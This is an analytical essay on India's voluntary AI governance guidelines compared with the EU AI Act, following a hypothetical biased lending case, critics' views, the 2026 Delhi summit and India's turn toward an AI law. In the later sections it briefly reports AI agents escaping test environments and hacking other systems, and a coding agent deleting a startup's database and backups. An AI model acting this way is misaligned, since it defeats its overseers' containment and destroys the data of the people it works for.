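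The EU system gives the startup a chance to find the problem before anyone loses a loan. After launch, the startup has to keep monitoring the model, the lender has to watch how it performs, and an authority can demand the documents and logs. Even so, someone has to think of comparing women shopkeepers with other borrowers, because a test that only compared all women with all men might miss the problem.

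In India, the fault could come to light through the lender's own checks, an RBI inspection, a report to the incident database or a pattern of complaints. Meena would struggle to start that process because she sees only her own rejection.

Under Article 86 of the EU Act, Meena could ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She could also complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. The Act gives her no right to compensation, but EU countries have separate laws against sex discrimination in services, and the explanation could help her bring a claim under them.

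Meena's position in India is weaker. She could complain through the lender's grievance channel and then to the RBI's ombudsman, but the ombudsman scheme of 2021 excluded lenders' commercial decisions, and a refusal to lend may well count as one. Consumer law may not help someone who never received the loan. The committee's table of harms lists four statutes that apply to discrimination in hiring, but has no entry for discrimination in lending. She might persuade the lender to reconsider, but she would probably get no compensation.

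In Europe, the startup does most of the compliance work before its first sale and can reuse it for every customer. In India it can sell sooner, but each lender may run its own checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the European work takes an engineer six months and each Indian lender's questions take one month. With two customers, the Indian route needs a third of the work. With six, the two are equal, and after that the European route takes less work. India's advantage is therefore greatest for a startup's first few customers, when it is likely to be short of money.

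Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told Murali Krishnan that a Bengaluru fintech startup could launch an AI underwriting model faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory system. When he said this in November 2025, the EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. His claim is plausible for a launch after 2027, but some of the time saved would come from skipping the test that might have helped Meena.

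### Can voluntary measures work?

Shefali Malhotra, a researcher at India's Digital Futures Lab, doubts that companies will regulate themselves well. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (2025), she points out that American companies that made voluntary pledges to the White House improved their safety testing but did much less to protect consumers and personal data. She sets five conditions for India's approach to work.

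The first is a competitive market, so that customers can leave a company that behaves badly. Malhotra cites a study by India's competition authority that found a few large firms dominating several layers of the AI industry. The committee's remedy was to widen access to data and computing power, including more than 38,000 subsidised graphics processors. Abhishek Singh, a committee member, had argued a month earlier that early regulation could itself favour big technology companies over Indian ones, according to Dinamalar. Both points are about helping startups compete, which does little for Meena because she doesn't choose her lender's software and can't punish its maker by going elsewhere.

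Malhotra also wants public money to serve social goals, and wants the government to be more open about how it spends that money. The government has moved in her direction. Aryan reported that the new AI group planned to concentrate funding on a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, and to look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Outsiders can check for those results, but the plan doesn't settle her complaint about transparency.

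Her third condition is a proper system for assessing risk, with mandatory, public incident reports. The committee chose confidential, voluntary reports because it feared that companies would hide failures if they expected penalties. That fear is reasonable, but the government could require companies to report serious incidents while promising not to punish them for what they report. It could also publish the findings without naming anyone.

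The fourth is independent audits under clear rules. The committee supported third-party audits and listed technical standards that auditors could use, including one for rating the fairness of AI systems. It did not settle who may audit or who would check the auditors' work. Without such rules, a startup could look for a lenient auditor.

The last condition is redress. Malhotra writes that the committee left grievance channels entirely to the companies that deploy AI. This is a little unfair, since the committee asked the government to make the channels mandatory and gave regulators a role in handling grievances. It also wanted the channels to be available in several languages, respond within a reasonable time and protect complainants from retaliation. But her main criticism stands, because the committee specified no deadline, remedy or route of appeal from a company's decision.

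Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, objected that the guidelines do not explain how India will reach its goals. She asked how the government would improve access to data when the quality of public data remains poor. A year later, the DEPA handbook partly answered the question about access, but sharing data securely does not improve its quality.

Aneja also told Murali Krishnan that the guidelines do not discuss market concentration, job losses, or psychological and environmental harm. She was at least partly wrong. The committee listed market concentration among the systemic risks, discussed harm to children's mental development, and recommended smaller models that use fewer resources. Her criticism is fairer on job losses, because the committee mentioned labour only as a subject for the AI Safety Institute to research.

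### Weak enforcement

The committee's case depends on the authorities enforcing existing law. Vrinda Pandey, a law student, argues that India has a poor record of doing so, and that voluntary rules need strong institutions behind them. In *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*, Pandey also criticises the committee for setting no penalties and for proposing institutions without statutory powers. In Murali Krishnan's article, the cybersecurity lawyer Pawan Duggal similarly objected that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the guidelines, and said that India needs a dedicated AI law.

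The committee agreed that existing laws work only if enforcement is predictable and timely. It recommended training for officials and police, and a circular listing the laws that apply to AI. Tech Policy Press' *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing* quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, defending a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". According to LexisNexis, he said at the launch that the government would act swiftly if a law became urgent. Matthan stressed that the guidelines were recommendations and that it was up to the government to carry them out.

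Weak enforcement is a problem for an AI law too. If the RBI lacks the staff to examine scoring models under its present powers, a new law won't provide them, and honest companies could end up doing paperwork that nobody reads. But a binding duty to test for bias and keep records would at least leave evidence for a court or a later inspection, while a careless company under a voluntary scheme may have no records.

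Pandey suggests a way to address the committee's worry about acting too early. Parliament could pass a law whose duties begin only once the AI Safety Institute has enough staff and companies know the technical requirements. The law would then expire after two or three years unless a review showed it was working. This would give startups time to prepare and limit the damage from a badly drafted rule, though companies might put off spending money to comply with duties that could soon expire.

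## 2026: the Delhi summit, frontier models and changes in Europe

Six weeks after the guidelines came out, Ravindran predicted that the excitement about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would cool. He told Warrier (2025), in the Rediff news site interview *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*, that the models would not "be able to deliver to the extent of the hype". He doubted that the current technology was the best route to superintelligence, and he thought the money could do more good elsewhere. He said that 95% of the AI capability needed for a tool to help every student in India already existed, but that the engineering and a way to reach remote users were missing.

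Ravindran was wrong about the models. By June 2026, Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, were discussing systems that find security flaws in software and exploit them in several steps without human help. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. His point about useful products has held up better, since products such as a good AI tutor don't need the ability to break encryption.

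In the Rediff interview he also said that people should never "give up our agency where the risk is high". His example was the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which nobody should leave to an automated system. This advice matters more if the models are stronger than he expected. But everyday cases are harder than his example, because a lender that saves money by removing human reviewers has a reason to decide the risk is low.

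### The Delhi summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Ravindran chaired its working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The group's members were governments and international organisations, with no companies. In June he described the work in an interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, which published an AI-generated transcript. He said that he and his co-chairs had agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI.

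The group produced a guidance note that 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation, skills and computing power, and leaves each country to decide how to handle them. Ravindran said that almost none of the 22 would have supported a more prescriptive text, and that such a text would not work anyway because every country has its own concerns.

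The first reason is probably right. The second is weaker, because the EU applies one prescriptive law to 27 countries with different languages and legal traditions. It can do so because it has a common parliament and court, which a summit lacks. Some risks also vary little from place to place, since a model that can break into a widely used program can do so in Chennai as well as in Berlin.

The other main result was the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice for places with little money or data. It could hold, for example, a test of whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Tamil. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, according to Ravindran, but the Commons did not get enough money to develop its own tests. In June it was still collecting other people's work and had not formally opened. That is a modest start, but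 voluntary testing in India will be of little use without tests that suit Indian users.

At the summit, AI companies also promised to consider the Global South and to publish figures on how people use their models. Ravindran said the organisers had kept these commitments "lightweight". Two companies declined to sign. Ravindran wants the figures partly because he counts job displacement as a safety issue, and a government can't plan for it without knowing which work AI is taking over. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, went much further and called for a comprehensive AI law that protects workers. The usage figures would help in drafting such a law, but companies can stop publishing them if they dislike the results.

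### Existential risk and the Global South

Some Western coverage complained that the summit had neglected safety. Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That figure is weak evidence against the complaint, because a session on cheap computing power would count towards the 60%.

His better argument was that countries have different priorities. He thought existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was a fine topic for countries that don't depend on AI for basic services. But many countries could use AI to improve health care, schools and public administration, and he considered it wrong to open the conversation there with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI".

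That is one chance in a million. He gave no basis for the number, which looks like a figure of speech, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk at 10% or more. If the risk is one in a million, a health minister in a poor country should think about clinics first, but if it is 10%, that country has as much to lose as a rich one and good reason to press the leading developers to slow down. It could do this and still put AI in its clinics, since Ravindran says most of the useful applications don't need more powerful models.

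He has since joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but he didn't discuss its work in the June interview. When asked which risk gets too little attention, he named people's emotional dependence on AI.

In September 2026 Ravindran told Warrier (2026), in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, that his biggest fear was that "humans are going to rush to deploy it before AI is ready". In *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (2026), apparently an earlier part of the same conversation, the interviewee says that people must make a long series of decisions before AI changes anything in the real world. That is less reassuring once AI agents can act directly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a startup's database and backups in nine seconds, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026).

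Ravindran's fear of rushed deployment is hard to reconcile with his committee's policy, which left most pre-launch testing to the companies. The obvious remedy is to require such testing, as the EU will for high-risk systems.

### Can rules about uses reach the model?

Ravindran admitted to Singh that the models that find software flaws had come as a surprise. The model's name is missing from the transcript, but he probably meant Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He said most people could not get access to it, and Nadkarni (2026) recounts in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that a deputy governor of the RBI was discussing "Mythos-class models" in the same month. Ravindran was more worried about open-weight models with similar abilities, which anyone can download.

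Ravindran argued that India should use frontier models to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers do, and he expected such checks to become a routine part of testing. But India would have to rely on foreign models for this, since only two countries, presumably the United States and China, control the most capable ones.

Rules about uses and harms deal with only part of this problem. Suppose a criminal abroad downloads an open-weight model and uses it to find a hole in an Indian bank's payment software. The RBI can make the bank strengthen its defences, and in June it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their weaknesses against frontier AI. The police can prosecute the criminal if they can find him. But the guidelines give no regulator the job of checking what a model can do before its developer releases it.

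The EU's list of high-risk uses has the same gap, because criminals ignore registration requirements. European lawmakers covered it with the AI Act's chapter on developers of general-purpose models. So frontier models strengthen the case for a narrow law on developers but add little to the case for copying Europe's rules on hiring or credit.

A narrow law would also have limits, because the main developers are outside India and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. India could still demand safety tests from companies that want to sell there. Ravindran suggested using India's large market as leverage in talks about access to frontier models. The same leverage could support safety rules, though he didn't propose that.

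He also conceded that the technology for techno-legal tools "is not there yet", and said India therefore has to think about self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting. This makes the voluntary measures a stopgap until the software is ready. A mandatory test could also serve as a stopgap, and he did not explain why the measures should be voluntary, apart from his general worry about stifling adoption.

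### Europe delays some rules and enforces others

Ravindran didn't bring up the EU's AI Act in the December 2025 or June 2026 interview, but events in Europe during 2026 are directly relevant to his committee's position.

Under the original Act, the duties for listed high-risk uses would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The amendments of July 2026 delayed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The harmonised standards for compliance were not ready.

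The delay is good evidence for Ravindran's caution, because European lawmakers set deadlines before anyone had worked out the tests. Pranav Rai (2026), a lawyer based in Singapore, argued in June that Europe's law shows why India may be right to build its capacity for oversight before passing a full statute. But the EU only postponed the duties, and companies and standards bodies now have a fixed date to work towards. India has no such date, which makes it easier to keep putting off the work.

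The chapter on general-purpose models went ahead. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

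These cases count against relying on sector regulators alone. The trouble began in the developers' own testing, before any bank or hospital was involved, so the regulators of those sectors would have had no reason to look. European lawmakers had given one authority general powers over developers, so they did not need to foresee the incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Commission may still fail, since some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Even if it succeeds, it will have used the chapter on general-purpose models while the high-risk duties that worry Indian startups were still on hold.

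### Do the old laws cover AI?

*Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026), an SCC Online essay that won a prize in a student law contest, disputes the committee's belief that existing laws can handle most harms. It argues that India's technology statutes assume conventional software, which follows instructions written by a programmer. Nobody writes out an AI model's behaviour in this way, and often nobody can explain it afterwards. The essay concludes that India needs a separate act with an independent ombudsperson, and objects that the guidelines leave users with no way to claim damages.

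*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examined one of those older laws, the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. Ravindran co-wrote this CeRAI working paper, so he was testing an assumption of his own committee. He and his three co-authors found that the Act defines harm and poor service broadly enough to include AI. It could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, one that misinforms a customer about refunds, or a self-driving car that overrides its passenger. People can claim compensation in such cases, so the essay's complaint about damages goes too far.

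But the authors also found large gaps:

- The Act doesn't apply to services that are free of charge, which may exclude many popular chatbots.
- Product liability claims don't cover economic loss. They cover emotional distress only when it comes with an injury, an illness or damage to property, so the emotional dependence that worries Ravindran may not count.
- A victim has to prove that a defect caused the harm. It is difficult to show that a chatbot's answers led someone to hurt themselves, especially when the fault lies in the overall design and not in one identifiable error.
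- The Act divides businesses into manufacturers, sellers and service providers, but these roles overlap in AI. If a diagnostic tool misses a cancer, the blame could lie with the developer, the maker of the scanner, the hospital, or the firm that supplied the training images.

On the last problem, the authors point to an American doctrine that makes every business in the chain of distribution liable. This helps the patient, who doesn't have to work out which company failed. But it could be hard on a startup that supplied one small component, and it doesn't fit easily with the committee's idea that liability should depend on each company's role.

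The essay is therefore right that proof is difficult, even though the Act's wording is flexible. Solving that problem doesn't necessarily require an AI law. The EU dealt with it mainly outside its AI Act, in a 2024 product liability directive that lets courts presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. India could amend its consumer law in a similar way.

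Kumar and colleagues knew of no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts. They suggest that consumer bodies and other enforcers lack technical skill and that consumers don't know their rights. Until someone brings a case, the claim that the Act covers AI remains an interpretation of its text. Kumar and colleagues don't ask for a general AI law but accept that India may need "complementary legal regimes".

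### What India has done since the guidelines

India has set up most of the bodies the committee asked for. The AI Governance and Economic Group has had its committee of experts since April 2026, and the AI Safety Institute is operating. According to Nadkarni's August column, the government was also supporting thirteen projects on topics such as bias and deepfake detection.

The existing-laws approach has had its clearest success with deepfakes, which Ravindran had singled out in 2025 as poorly covered. In February 2026 the government amended the rules under the Information Technology Act. Platforms must now label synthetic content and take it down within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, calls these India's first binding rules specific to AI. The government acted within months and without a new statute. Pattanaik objects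 that a single ministry can revoke such rules just as easily, since Parliament never voted on them.

Other parts of the old law remain unclear. The committee had asked for a clear definition of "intermediaries", but when an opposition MP asked in the summer whether chatbots count as such, a junior IT minister replied that it depends on the service.

Sector regulators have been more active than before, but have mostly issued drafts. In June the RBI published draft guidance on the risks of models that lenders use, including those they buy from other companies. If the final version is strict, it could help people in Meena's position. The telecom regulator followed on 30 October with draft guidelines on responsible AI, which Shishir Kumar Rai describes in *TRAI & AI* (2026). Current rules leave the regulator a gap to fill. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*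 (2025) gives the example of an AI system that consistently gives one group of customers worse service. India's cybersecurity rules don't require a report, because the service still works.

Bose (2026), a professor of competition law, prefers this division of labour. He thinks that sector experts should write the rules while so much about AI is unknown, and that a separate law would add to already cluttered regulations. His concern is fair, but several regulators writing their own AI rules will also add to the clutter.

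Sector regulators also do little about the government's own use of AI. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system cut off thousands of families, and no law required an official to check its decisions. No sector regulator supervises a state welfare office the way the RBI supervises a bank, and this gap is one of the better arguments for a general law.

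### The government turns towards a law

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. On 11 June 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that India did need one. In early July, S. Krishnan of MeitY said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He added that existing law had been adequate until then.

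Frontier models seem to have contributed to the change. Krishnan pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now controlling access to some of these models (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He still wanted rules that would not stifle innovation.

In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he said he wanted to combine law with technology and give industry the main responsibility for AI's risks. The new approach may therefore keep much of the committee's thinking. Later that month he said the risks now warranted a law, but he proposed no specific duties, according to EconoTimes' *India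 Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The consultation paper was still not out on 6 December, and there was no government bill. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This fits the committee's warning about writing rules too early. But the models will probably keep changing, and if each advance is a reason to wait, there may never be a good time for India to legislate.
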